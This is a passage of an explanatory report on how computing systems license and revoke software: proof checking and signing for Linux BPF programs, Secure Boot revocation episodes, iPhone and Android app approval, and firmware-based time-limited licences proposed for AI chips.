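That can never happen, because the only negative possibility is −134. But the rule for AND treats each bit as separately unknown, which loses the fact that they are all the same. A mixture of bits could give −136, so the verifier goes on to the next instruction and rejects the program because that instruction reads an uninitialised register.

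Under BCF, the kernel instead requests a proof that no 32-bit number passes both tests. An existing solver, cvc5, produces a 715-step proof of about 17 kilobytes. The checker confirms the proof, and the verifier drops the impossible path.

The solver can run to more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust it, because a mistake in it would only produce a proof that the checker rejects. The checker has about 5,000 lines. It reads a proof once, in order, and tests each step against one of 50 rules. The longest proof in Sun's tests was 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check.

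Sun and Su tested BCF on 512 safe programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected, and it accepted 403 of them, or 79%. This is a large improvement, but the figure may not hold for BPF programs in general, because a few causes of rejection may account for much of it. The collection began as 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source code with different settings. Sun removed those that the verifier analysed in the same way, but acknowledged that many of the remaining programs had been rejected for similar reasons.

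BCF also doesn't catch unsafe programs that the verifier accepts by mistake. The kernel requests a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program, so the trusted code still includes the old verifier and now also includes the proof checker.

Sun sent the developers 17 patches (proposed changes), marked as a request for comments. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, wrote "This is not a review yet" and asked what kinds of failure the collection contained. Sun answered with more examples, but the thread still contained no full review by early February 2026.

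### Certificates for whole programs

Other researchers want to go back to Necula and Lee's division of labour, in which the supplier proves the whole program and the kernel only checks the proof. VEP, by Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, starts from a C program with notes about what should be true at each point. One tool proves the notes correct, a compiler carries the notes and proofs over into BPF instructions, and a small checker in the kernel confirms the result. Wu and colleagues hope VEP will replace the present verifier. But even simple facts need long proofs. VEP's solver generated 138 lines to show that a number between 0 and 99 is still no more than 100 after the program adds 1.

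*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), an abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference of October 2026, outlines a more specialised design from the Technical University of Munich. Each certificate lists facts about one program in a restricted language made for BPF. For a loop, one such fact might be how the loop's counter relates to the end of a packet. The checker confirms that this relation holds when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it is enough to prove every memory access safe. The checker does not have to work through the loop pass by pass.

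Necula and Lee had to write such statements by hand. Fink notes that a compiler may already have worked them out while translating the program, but normally discards them before the kernel sees the code.

The Munich group has an early prototype that handles some BPF programs, including ones with loops. Its first experiments suggest that checking a certificate is especially worthwhile for larger programs. The group's hardest problem is specifying what counts as a safe BPF program. Today that depends on the verifier's code, which developers change as they add kernel features. A certificate scheme needs the same rules in a form that both the proof generator and the checker can use, and somebody has to keep them up to date. Fink asked the BPF community whether that was feasible.

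### Why administrators also wanted signatures

Even a better verifier would not show an administrator whether a program belongs on the machine. Suppose one BPF program copies network traffic to a company's monitoring system and another copies it to a thief. Both may finish on time and stay within their permitted memory. They differ in who wrote them and why, which the verifier does not check.

KP Singh, a BPF developer central to the signing work, wrote in his slides, *BPF Signing*, that signing is meant to confirm who built a program and that nobody has altered it, and to let administrators set policies based on the signer. Oracle, which publishes its own version of Linux, also treats signing as a way to control where programs come from, and verification as the source of safety.

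BPF programs are awkward to sign, because the bytes that a developer compiles are not the bytes that the kernel loads. Kernel versions arrange their internal data differently, so software on each machine adjusts the program to the local kernel just before loading it. Any adjustment would invalidate a signature on the original. Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, describes the solution that Singh got into version 6.18 of Linux:

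1. The developer packs the real program and its data into a payload, and generates a small extra program called a loader, which needs no adjustment.
2. The loader contains the payload's hash. The developer signs the loader.
3. The kernel checks the signature on the loader and runs it.
4. The loader hashes the payload. If the hash matches, it adjusts the real program to the local kernel and loads it.

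The verifier still checks both programs.

### The dispute over Hornet

Singh's scheme left the last check to the loader, and this caused a dispute that lasted more than a year. The Linux kernel consults components called security modules before it allows a sensitive action. Under the scheme in version 6.18, it consulted them after checking the loader's signature but before the loader had checked the payload. A module could therefore record a success for a program that later failed to load.

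Blaise Boscaccy, a programmer at Microsoft, proposed his own module, Hornet. It used one signature to cover the loader and the hashes of the payload, and the kernel itself checked both. The Linux kernel documentation page *Hornet* lists the module's purposes as locking down production machines, providing evidence for auditors, and catching programs altered on their way from the developer.

The BPF developers objected early. Singh (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/4] Introducing Hornet LSM*, insisted that nobody could add signing for BPF's users without its maintainers' agreement. According to Alden, he also argued that two signature schemes would confuse people, and that signing a loader was as good as signing everything, because the loader would reject a payload with the wrong hash. Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, whose signature covers the whole file even though the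 extracted files have no signatures of their own.

Singh repeatedly asked what security policy needed the extra check. Paul Moore, who maintains the security module system, had no single use in mind and replied that users should be able to set their own policies.

Singh was right that the chain of checks held together, provided the loader really contained the last check. But someone deciding whether to sign another company's finished loader cannot see this at a glance, as James Bottomley, another kernel developer, objected in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* (2026). Under the kernel's scheme at the time, he would have had to take the loader apart and analyse it, whereas with Hornet he could read the payload's hash directly from the signature.

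Moore put Hornet into the changes queued for the next version of Linux. In June 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, ordered Hornet's removal. Moore quoted him in the same thread as saying "I'm not ever going to pull it". Torvalds wrote there that he was not competent to choose between the two designs and had to rely on the maintainers, three of whom had objected. He also saw no point in letting a security module check whether a signature had passed, since a program that failed would not load anyway. That argument answered the complaint about the loader's own signature, but not the one about the payload, which the kernel had still not checked when it called the module.

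Within a week of that exchange, the BPF developer Daniel Borkmann proposed a change that met the main objection. With this change, the kernel joins the payload to the loader and checks one signature over both before it consults any security module (Borkmann (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next v3 0/6] Verify BPF signed loader at load time*), so the loader no longer has anything to check. Borkmann acknowledged that Boscaccy had proposed a signature over both parts in several forms. Moore offered, in *[PATCH bpf-next v4 3/9] bpf* (2026), to drop his remaining objection if Borkmann combined two of the patches.

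The new check was added to the main kernel during work on version 7.3, which came out on 18 October 2026, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). It gives users the check that Hornet was meant to provide, although Hornet itself was never merged.

### Two checks, and how to withdraw each

*BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". The signature shows who approved a program, but the program must still pass the verifier, which limits what it can do, and whoever loads it needs the same privileges as for an unsigned one. Singh, Boscaccy and Oracle disagreed about details or had different products to support, but all of them wanted to keep the verifier and add signatures.

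Linux still loads unsigned programs by default. An administrator who wants to ban them has to add a policy, for example through a security module, that also specifies whose signatures to accept. Otherwise an intruder with enough privileges could sign a program with a new key and supply that key along with the program. For this reason Linux now has a separate store of keys for BPF, which the machine's operator fills during startup and then closes to new keys. Unlike an iPhone's owner, the operator therefore chooses which issuer the device trusts.

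The operator can withdraw approval by removing a key, which stops any further program signed with it from loading under that store. But an intruder with full administrative rights could also empty the store, and no program that relied on it could then load until the machine restarted. The documentation describes a setting that prevents this, but with it on, the operator has to restart the machine to remove a stolen key.

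The verifier's rules change only with a new kernel, which can reject programs that an older one accepted. Wu and colleagues describe a faulty C program that makes the kernel write 20 bytes into a space meant for one byte. In the compiled version, the extra bytes can land in a neighbouring space that also belongs to the program, so the kernel is not harmed. Linux 5.10 accepts this program, but Linux 5.15 rejects it.

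### What kernel developers expected in 1998

Linux programmers discussed proof-carrying code in September 1998, three years before the exchange about NetBSD. Dave Wragg explained that a proof could be as simple as a set of notes about types, like those in Java for small devices. He thought this could work for programs from a Java compiler and suspected it would also work for BPF, although he said he knew next to nothing about BPF.

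Wragg was much more doubtful about proofs for the kernel's own code. Most of it is in C, and a C program can follow every type rule and still write to memory that the kernel has since reassigned. Citing Turing, he concluded that proofs would probably be of little use in traditional kernel programming.

His guess about BPF was a good one. Automatic checking works there because the programs are small and the kernel can refuse any it cannot check. Wragg's appeal to Turing is weaker because, as Augustsson later told the NetBSD developers, a supplier has to prove only its own program. VEP does this for short C programs. But ordinary kernel modules are larger and can do anything the kernel can. Linux can require a signature on a module, but it has no verifier that limits what the module does once loaded.

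## Secure Boot and the difficulty of revoking approved software

Linux's checks on BPF programs and kernel modules help only if the kernel is genuine. An attacker who replaces the kernel, or the program that loads it, can remove these checks. On a PC, Secure Boot guards against this by letting the machine start only software that a trusted body has approved. Since 2006 it has been part of UEFI, the industry standard for the firmware that starts a PC, and most PCs now ship with it turned on.

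Secure Boot also provides the best evidence of how revocation by list works in practice. Several times since 2020, people have found serious flaws in start-up software that PCs worldwide already accepted.

### Two lists and the keys that control them

The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, describes four items that the firmware stores:

- The allowed list holds certificates and hashes of software that the PC may start.
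- The forbidden list holds certificates and hashes of software that it must refuse.
- The key exchange keys belong to the bodies that may change either list.
- The platform key belongs to the body that may change the key exchange keys. Each PC has only one, normally the manufacturer's.

Before starting a program, the firmware checks the forbidden list and refuses the program if its hash, or a certificate that matches its signature, is on the list. Otherwise the firmware looks for a match on the allowed list, and refuses the program if it finds none. The boot loader, which loads the operating system, then usually checks the kernel in the same way. Some PCs skip the check on familiar components to start faster, so they may not consult the forbidden list every time.

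### Microsoft as issuer

PC makers fill in the lists at the factory, and nearly all of them include Microsoft's certificates. According to Microsoft, every Windows device has carried the same set since Windows first supported Secure Boot. One certificate covers Windows itself, and another covers start-up software from other companies, which must pass Microsoft's tests. Microsoft also has a key exchange key on these machines and writes the updates to the forbidden list.

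Linux distributors depend on Microsoft too. Microsoft signs a small boot loader called shim, which contains a distributor's own certificate and uses it to check the rest of that distributor's software. Debian (2026), one of the largest Linux distributors, acknowledges that this makes Microsoft a "gatekeeper" for Linux on most machines, and that this is very unpopular with some people.

A PC's owner can usually avoid the gatekeeper by turning Secure Boot off or installing other keys, which an iPhone's owner cannot do. The NSA tested PCs that trusted only certificates and hashes it had chosen. Its *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) reports that these PCs were already protected against several of the later attacks before anyone had discovered the flaws behind them. A short allowed list leaves less to revoke, but the NSA judged that maintaining one was too much work for most organisations.

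### BootHole and the generation numbers

In 2020 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. Many distributors had signed their own copies of GRUB, often in several versions, and every copy had a different hash.

Revoking one of Microsoft's certificates would have blocked all of them with a single entry. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a design document for shim, explains that this was impractical because the certificates also covered many harmless programs, including the start-up code on plug-in cards. Even the lower-level certificates that Microsoft used for signing each covered about a year's worth of software.

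The industry instead added 150 hashes and 3 certificates to the forbidden list. These took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically sets aside for the list. With earlier entries, the list could now reach almost 15 kilobytes, leaving room for only one more addition as large as this one. Some older PCs could not fit all the new entries.

Besides taking up storage, revocation required each distributor to plan, build and test replacements. The shim developers expected many more months of upgrades, with "a long tail that may last years". In April 2021, Eclypsium (2021) said the response was still going on.

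The shim developers and Microsoft then designed a more compact method, called SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting). Each signed component carries a name and a generation number, and the PC stores the lowest number that it will accept for each name. A flaw in GRUB would lead to these steps:

1. GRUB's current generation is 3. Distributors fix the flaw and sign new copies numbered 4.
2. An update raises the PC's stored minimum for GRUB from 3 to 4.
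3. Shim now refuses every copy numbered 3 or lower, whichever distributor signed it.
4. After the next flaw, the minimum rises to 5. The new number replaces the old one, so it takes up no more space.

If one distributor makes a mistake of its own, it can raise a separate number for its product, and the others don't have to release anything. Distributors can also use that number to retire a product they no longer maintain.

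SBAT revokes software by changing a rule, as a new theorem would on Yang's processor, but shim checks only the generation number. Shim relies on the distributor that signed a copy numbered 4 to have included the fixes.

A higher minimum can also stop a machine from booting when its owner has done nothing wrong. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, noted that some vendors' updates that year had caused failures on PCs with two operating systems. On such a machine, an update for one system can raise the minimum before the other has a new enough boot loader.

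SBAT also doesn't remove the need for the forbidden list, because the oldest copies of shim don't enforce SBAT. In July 2026 TechSpot reported that PCs had kept accepting flawed copies of shim from suppliers including Red Hat, openSUSE and Oracle, because nobody had revoked those copies when the flaws became known. Some of the copies were older than SBAT.

### The staged revocation of Windows boot managers

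Microsoft had the same problem with its own software. In January 2022 it fixed a flaw in the Windows boot manager, the program that loads Windows, but the old copies still had valid signatures. An attacker could therefore put an old copy on a PC that had the fix, and the PC would accept it. Malware called BlackLotus did this. In June 2023 the NSA warned administrators not to treat the threat as fully resolved. It advised most administrators against blocking the old copies by hash, because there were more copies than the forbidden list could hold.

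Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has revised many times, records how the revocation has gone:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft releases the first protections, turned off by default |
| July 2023 | It simplifies the steps for turning them on |
| April 2024 | It gives up listing individual boot managers and plans to forbid the certificate behind all of them |
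| July 2024 | It asks organisations to start applying the revocation |
| January 2026 | The earliest date it had set for making the revocation compulsory passes |
| Summer 2026 | It has still not announced a date |

Forbidding the certificate takes only one entry, but it blocks good boot managers along with bad ones, because Microsoft signed them all under the same 2011 certificate. Each PC therefore has to take four steps in order. It adds a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the allowed list. It installs a boot manager signed under that certificate. It puts the 2011 certificate on the forbidden list. It stores a minimum version number, much like SBAT's, so that later boot managers can refuse to run if they are out of date. A PC that took the third step before the second could not start Windows, so Microsoft designed the update to prevent this.

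Even when the steps are done in the right order, the third has side effects. The PC will no longer start from older recovery discs, USB drives or network servers. Microsoft explains that an organisation that starts its PCs over a network can't update the server's boot files until every PC that uses the server has the new certificate. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the revocation.

Some systems could not take the update. Certain virtual machines running on VMware's software would fail to start afterwards. Microsoft held back the revocation on some HP computers, devices with Qualcomm's firmware and machines with one of Symantec's encryption products. Each PC's firmware has to carry out the change, and Microsoft said it could not test every combination of hardware and firmware. It asked organisations to try the change on one device of each type first.

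Microsoft (2023) said it was phasing in the revocation to reduce the impact on customers and industry partners. The delay is defensible. An attacker needed physical access or administrator rights to use BlackLotus, so many owners were probably more likely to end up with a PC that would not start than to be attacked. But four and a half years after Microsoft fixed the original flaw, a PC would still accept the old boot managers unless someone had chosen to apply the revocation. Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice, so compulsory revocation is unlikely before 2027.

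### PKfail: test keys in finished products

Both cases so far began with honest mistakes in signed software. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly disclosed a problem with the keys themselves, which it called PKfail. American Megatrends International, which supplies firmware to PC makers, had generated platform keys for testing. The makers should have replaced these with their own keys before selling their products, but Binarly found hundreds of products that still used a test key.

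Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reported 813 affected products. Some of the keys had "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. According to Candid.Technology, the affected firmware that Binarly found dated from May 2012 to June 2024, and over 10% of the firmware images in its collection had an untrusted key. Binarly later learned of more products, and CCStartup reported a total of 972 models, about 490 of which used a key whose secret half had leaked on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

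Whoever holds the secret half of a platform key can change the key exchange keys, and through them both lists. Microsoft could not protect a PC whose maker had been careless with its platform key, however careful Microsoft was with its own keys. Adding another entry to the forbidden list would not solve the problem either, since the holder of the platform key can change that list. The affected PCs needed new platform keys, so owners had to wait for new firmware from the maker or use a replacement tool that, according to CERT/CC, Microsoft and its partners had released.

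The makers could have avoided this with a check before shipping, which required no new technology. For twelve years, either nobody made that check or nobody acted on the result. The NSA now advises organisations to inspect the keys on new PCs, which in effect leaves the check to the buyer.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original certificates dated from 2011 and lasted 15 years. Its key exchange certificate expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' software on 27 June, and the one for Windows on 19 October. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm Itelio, the expirations affected all Windows systems released since 2012, except the Copilot+ PCs of 2025.

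The PCs would keep working. As Debian explained, firmware should ignore the dates on these certificates under the UEFI specification, so software that already had a valid signature would still start. By contrast, under the expiry-based licences that some researchers propose for AI chips, the device would stop or slow down. Old PCs risked missing future updates, because Microsoft could no longer sign anything new under the old certificates. Without the 2023 certificates, according to Microsoft (2026), a PC could not receive new protections for the start-up process and might not block boot loaders that turned out to be dangerous. It would still run everything approved in the past but could not receive later revocations.

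Microsoft began replacing its certificate late. Debian cites a rule of thumb that an issuer should begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which here would have been early 2019. Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 but did not begin signing other companies' software with them until October 2025, eight months before the old one expired. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* and Debian describe a stopgap, a shim signed under both the old and new certificates. Some new PCs already refused older software because they came with only the new certificates.

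For Windows users, most of the change happened automatically. The January 2026 updates covered the first group of devices that Microsoft had "high confidence" it could update safely (Microsoft, *Updates and announcements*, 2026). According to Windows Latest (2026), Microsoft extended the update to most supported consumer PCs in June, after nearly two years of cautious progress.

Other devices were harder to update. The maker's platform key controls changes to the key exchange keys, so Microsoft needs the maker's cooperation to replace its own key exchange key. If the maker no longer supports a model, Windows Update may be unable to install the new key. In *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, Collins (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had blocked the update on some devices because it failed on them.

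When the last certificate expired in October, Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) predicted that most PCs would still start as usual. Twelve days later, Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) said that expiry did not stop Windows from starting but could limit later protection.

Firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date, so a PC accepts the old boot managers until their certificate is on the PC's forbidden list. The certificate's expiry in October therefore did not complete their revocation.

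### What a regulator would inherit

A government that wanted to stop a program from starting on PCs would already have much of what it needs. Microsoft's certificates are on nearly every PC, so an order to Microsoft alone could reach most of the market. Adding an entry to the forbidden list is technically simple.

Revocation took years because Microsoft and the Linux distributors had to make sure that harmless machines would still work afterwards. They moved slowly even though they had strong reasons to act and a replacement for everything they revoked. A regulator that banned a program with no approved replacement would cut off the program's users on the first day. The regulator could accept that, but the more hospitals or businesses relied on the program, the more pressure there would be to delay.

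A regulator could avoid some of the delay through better design. Version numbers take less space than lists of hashes, and an issuer can distribute new certificates years before it needs them. Equipment with a single maker and few firmware versions, which might include some data-centre chips, should be easier to test than the whole PC market. These measures don't help customers who depend on the software that the regulator wants to ban.

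Secure Boot is also designed for owners who want its protection. If the boot-manager revocation stops a PC from starting, Microsoft tells the owner to turn Secure Boot off and restore the factory keys, which undoes the revocation. A regulator trying to restrain owners would have to remove that option, and a mistaken revocation could then leave a working machine unusable until its maker repaired it.

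## Who may approve apps on phones

On phones, licensing covers apps as well as the kind of start-up software that Secure Boot checks on a PC. Phones are the largest working example of licensing for software, and two companies control most of it outside China. Apple has decided which apps an iPhone may run since it opened the App Store in 2008. Google let Android users install almost anything until September 2026, when it began checking who wrote the apps.

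### Apple's signature on every app

An iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved, with a few exceptions such as apps a developer is testing. A developer pays a yearly fee and receives a certificate from Apple. Apple's reviewers check each version of an app against the company's guidelines, and Apple signs the versions that pass. The guidelines also cover payments and content, so the phone enforces Apple's commercial rules as strictly as its security rules.

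Apple can also disable apps that people have already installed. It gives companies a separate certificate for internal apps, which skip Apple's review. In January 2019 Apple revoked Facebook's certificate because Facebook had used it to give the public an app that collected their data. Facebook's other internal apps then stopped opening on its employees' phones.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on the largest technology platforms, ended Apple's monopoly on distributing iPhone apps in the EU by forcing it to allow other app stores. Users there have been able to install these stores since March 2024, and Apple later let some developers offer apps from their own websites. But Apple is still the issuer, because it puts each of these apps through a shorter review, called notarisation, and the phone refuses any app that fails.

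### How Android's developer verification works

Android apps have always carried signatures, but developers make their own keys and the phone does not ask who owns them. The signature shows only that an update comes from whoever made the previous version. In August 2025, Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, announced that Google would require a verified developer to register every app. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the plan, a developer has to:

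- pay Google a fee and accept its terms;
- submit government-issued identification;
- provide evidence of holding the secret key that signs the apps;
- list the identifiers of all the apps.

When someone installs an app, a Google service on the phone called Android Developer Verifier checks whether the app is registered. If it isn't, the phone blocks the normal installation. The requirement also covers updates. An entry in Google's register serves as a certificate issued by Google, even for apps distributed outside Google's own store.

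The check applies to certified devices, which come with Google's services and its malware scanner, Play Protect. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. The check covers phones running Android 7 or later, so many owners will get a restriction that did not exist when they bought their phones. It does not affect versions of Android without Google's certification, such as GrapheneOS.

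### The route for experienced users

Google's first announcement offered no way round the check for ordinary users. After complaints, it added what it calls the advanced flow, which works as follows:

1. The user turns on the phone's developer options and chooses to allow apps from unverified developers.
2. The user enters a PIN or equivalent and confirms that nobody is pressuring them.
3. The phone restarts.
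4. The user waits 24 hours.
5. The user returns to the setting, confirms the choice and allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) explains that Google designed these steps against scammers who stay on the phone with a victim and talk them through turning off security settings. Restarting the phone cuts off the call and any remote access, and the wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help. Afterwards the phone still shows a warning about each unverified app, but the user can tap "Install Anyway".

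People can avoid the wait by using a developers' tool called ADB to install an app from a computer. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing identification and share their apps with up to 50 devices. Google originally set the limit at 20.

### Where the rollout stands

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google announces the requirement |
| March 2026 | Verification opens to all developers |
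| August 2026 | Google launches the advanced flow and the hobbyist accounts |
| 30 September 2026 | Checks begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| January 2027 | Planned start of the worldwide rollout |
| Following months | Planned extension to every country and every source of apps |

The September launch covers only seven participating stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Google had planned a wider launch, which Frey had said would cover any app installed on a certified device in the four countries. Simons (2026) reported in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the worldwide rollout will begin with the same seven stores. As of early December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply to an app downloaded from its developer's website, even in Brazil.

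Most people will probably not notice the change. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's claim that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. Google registered most apps in its own store automatically, so this figure doesn't show that developers support the plan. Opposition is common among users with strong views. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll of an Android news site's readers, in which 82% of respondents called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open. These readers are likely to care more about the change than most phone owners.

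### What the malware figures show

Google's stated reason is that anonymity lets criminals return with another harmful app soon after Google takes one down. In 2025 Frey reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" (apps downloaded from the web) than on Google Play. In March 2026 Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Google did not explain in either announcement how it had counted.

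Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how well verification will work. Google checks developers' identities and reviews their apps on Google Play, but verification extends only the identity check to the rest of Android. Frey compared it to an airport that confirms who a traveller is but leaves the bags to somebody else. Comparing Google Play with the open web doesn't show how much of the difference comes from checking identities and how much from reviewing apps.

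Google should have better evidence, because it began verifying developers on Google Play in 2023 and could compare the amount of malware there before and after. Frey wrote that the company had seen "firsthand" how much this helped, but gave no numbers. Forsythe cited a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion, but those figures cover all scams, including many that don't involve an app. The September launch won't settle the question either, because it covers established stores, while the malware that worries Google mostly comes from elsewhere.

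The main technical objection comes from F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps. Its *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* argues that verification cannot stop anyone from distributing malware the first time, and can only slow down a known offender, who has to create or buy another account. Exploder, the signed ActiveX control, exposed the same weakness in 1996. Slowing offenders down still has some value, because a scammer who releases dozens of apps a month relies on replacing them cheaply and would have to keep finding new identities. How much this helps depends on the price of a false or borrowed identity, for which Google has published no estimate.

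### Anonymity, cost and Google's discretion

In February 2026 more than 30 organisations signed an open letter asking Google to drop the plan. Nextcloud (2026), a software company that signed it, published the text. The signatories object that the fee and paperwork will burden volunteers, that sanctions will prevent Google from registering developers in some countries, and that governments could demand the developers' personal details. According to F-Droid, over 70 organisations had signed by July.

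F-Droid builds apps from public source code, so that users can trust an app without knowing who wrote it. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the project says it cannot register apps on behalf of their developers or force independent contributors to register. It warned in 2025 that the rule would "end the F-Droid project" as people knew it.

Google has partly addressed these complaints. Hobbyists pay nothing, registering an app takes less than ten minutes by Google's estimate, and the company has published a guide for apps in open-source stores. These measures deal with most of the cost but do much less for anonymity. An account limited to 50 devices is enough for a school class, but someone who writes a privacy tool for the public must either identify themselves or ask every user to go through the advanced flow.

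Google's terms also give it a lot of discretion. It may close a developer's account for distributing "malware or other harmful applications", and F-Droid points out that the terms never define malware. F-Droid fears that Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, could one day apply the word to ad blockers. Unlike the rule-setter for Yang's processor, Google can decide case by case. Google doesn't review an app before registering it but can later punish the developer for what the app contains, so Frey's airport comparison is incomplete.

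F-Droid would prefer to let users choose which verifiers to trust, much as the operator of a Linux machine chooses whose BPF signatures to accept. No single company could then shut a developer out. But a scammer who can talk a victim into turning off a security setting could also talk them into adding a malicious verifier, so the phone would still need something like Google's one-day wait.

### Apps removed under government pressure

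ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of agents from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Apple removed it from the App Store in October 2025 without a court order, citing information from law enforcement about risks to officers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, says that Apple acted at least partly because of threats from the US government, and that Google quickly and voluntarily followed.

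From 19 January 2025, a US law penalised app stores that distributed TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and Apple and Google removed it from their American stores. Copies already on phones stayed there, and TikTok offered Android users a download from its own website. iPhone users had no equivalent, because their phones would not have installed an app downloaded that way. Apple and Google restored TikTok on 13 February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not be punished.

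Once Google's check covers every source of apps, a download like TikTok's will install normally only if its developer is in good standing with Google. A government could then ask Google to remove a developer from the register, which would affect every store and website at once. Users could still install the app through ADB or the advanced flow, but Keep Android Open notes that Google delivers the advanced flow through its own services and can change or withdraw it without updating Android.

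The register itself is another source of pressure. EFF gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance, in a country where distributing it could lead to prosecution. The developer would have to trust Google not to hand over their name. Google's offer of free accounts does not solve this problem for an app with a large audience.

A government that wants to block an app now only has to persuade or compel the issuer, rather than design a blocking mechanism or pass a law to get one installed. None of this shows that Google built the register for governments. Brazil's banking federation welcomed it as protection against fraud, and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand also praised it, according to Frey.

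### Doctorow and Bellovin on locked computers

Cory Doctorow, whose warning Yang tried to answer with his processor, argued in a talk in 2011 that restrictions of this kind end in software that works against a computer's owner. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer can run any program. Nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that some authority dislikes.
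2. The nearest substitute is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches for forbidden programs and stops them.
3. Owners would remove this software if they could, so whoever installs it has to hide it or protect it from them.
4. The computer now contains something that its owner cannot inspect or control, and criminals can take advantage of it too.

Doctorow's example was a set of music CDs that Sony BMG sold in 2005. The discs secretly installed copy-protection software that hid any file whose name began with certain characters, and malware writers soon used it to hide their own files.

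The iPhone is a counterexample to the second step. It blocks every program that Apple has not approved instead of watching for forbidden ones, and Apple does this openly. Android Developer Verifier is closer to what Doctorow described, because according to F-Droid the owner cannot disable or remove it. F-Droid even calls it a virus, which is an exaggeration, since Google announced the service publicly and an owner can get past it in a day. Still, Google has added a component to phones that people already own, and its purpose is to block some of the owners' instructions.

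Intel announced a plan under which computers would run only programs from trusted sources. Steven Bellovin, who had discussed signed drivers with the NetBSD developers in 2001, called this "a very bad idea" in *Intel's "Known-Good" Plan* (2010). His objection to signed drivers also applies to this plan, since a program from a known author is not necessarily good.

The idea has since been tried on phones on a huge scale, and their security record is better than Bellovin's verdict implies. Google's figures, though flawed, suggest that malware is much rarer where a company vets apps than where nobody does. Still, harmful apps got into Google Play between 2016 and 2021, and spyware such as Pegasus has entered iPhones through flaws in software that Apple had signed. Phones also keep apps separate and ask the user before an app can read contacts or location. These protections need no issuer, so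 signing cannot be the only reason phones are safe.

Doctorow's worry about control has held up better than his prediction about hidden software. Apple removed ICEBlock with the same power it uses to remove malware, and needed no spyware to do it. An iPhone has no setting that lets its owner allow malware removal but refuse removals like this one.

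## Time-limited licences for AI chips

An entry on Secure Boot's forbidden list takes effect on a PC only once the PC has received it. Someone who had smuggled AI chips past an export ban would keep such entries from reaching them. Offline licensing avoids this problem by making a chip stop or slow down unless it has an unexpired licence. The chip can check the licence without a network connection, and the issuer can withdraw permission by not renewing it.

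The idea grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips, and later asked for technical ways to support the controls. Two broad surveys proposed licences in January 2024: a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) then worked out a minimal version that some existing chips might be able to receive as a firmware update.

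### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie's licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, the number of the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. A regulator signs the file, and the chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key.

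1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, offer a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for instance) and carry the regulator's valid signature.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
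4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The chip works normally while the counter falls with each clock cycle.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. The owner can store several in advance, so that work continues without a break.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips. The rising licence number prevents reuse on the same chip, because a chip that has used licence 42 accepts only 43 or higher. A chip with nowhere safe to record that number could instead generate a new random number each time it starts and send it to the regulator, who signs a reply containing it. The chip would reject an old reply because it would contain the wrong number, but the owner would have to contact the regulator at every start.

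Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. The count stops when the chip is switched off, so a "90-day" licence allows 90 days of use. A chip stored with an unused licence would still work years later. A partly used licence is lost when the power goes off, because saving the remaining allowance would require memory that the owner could not reset to an earlier value.

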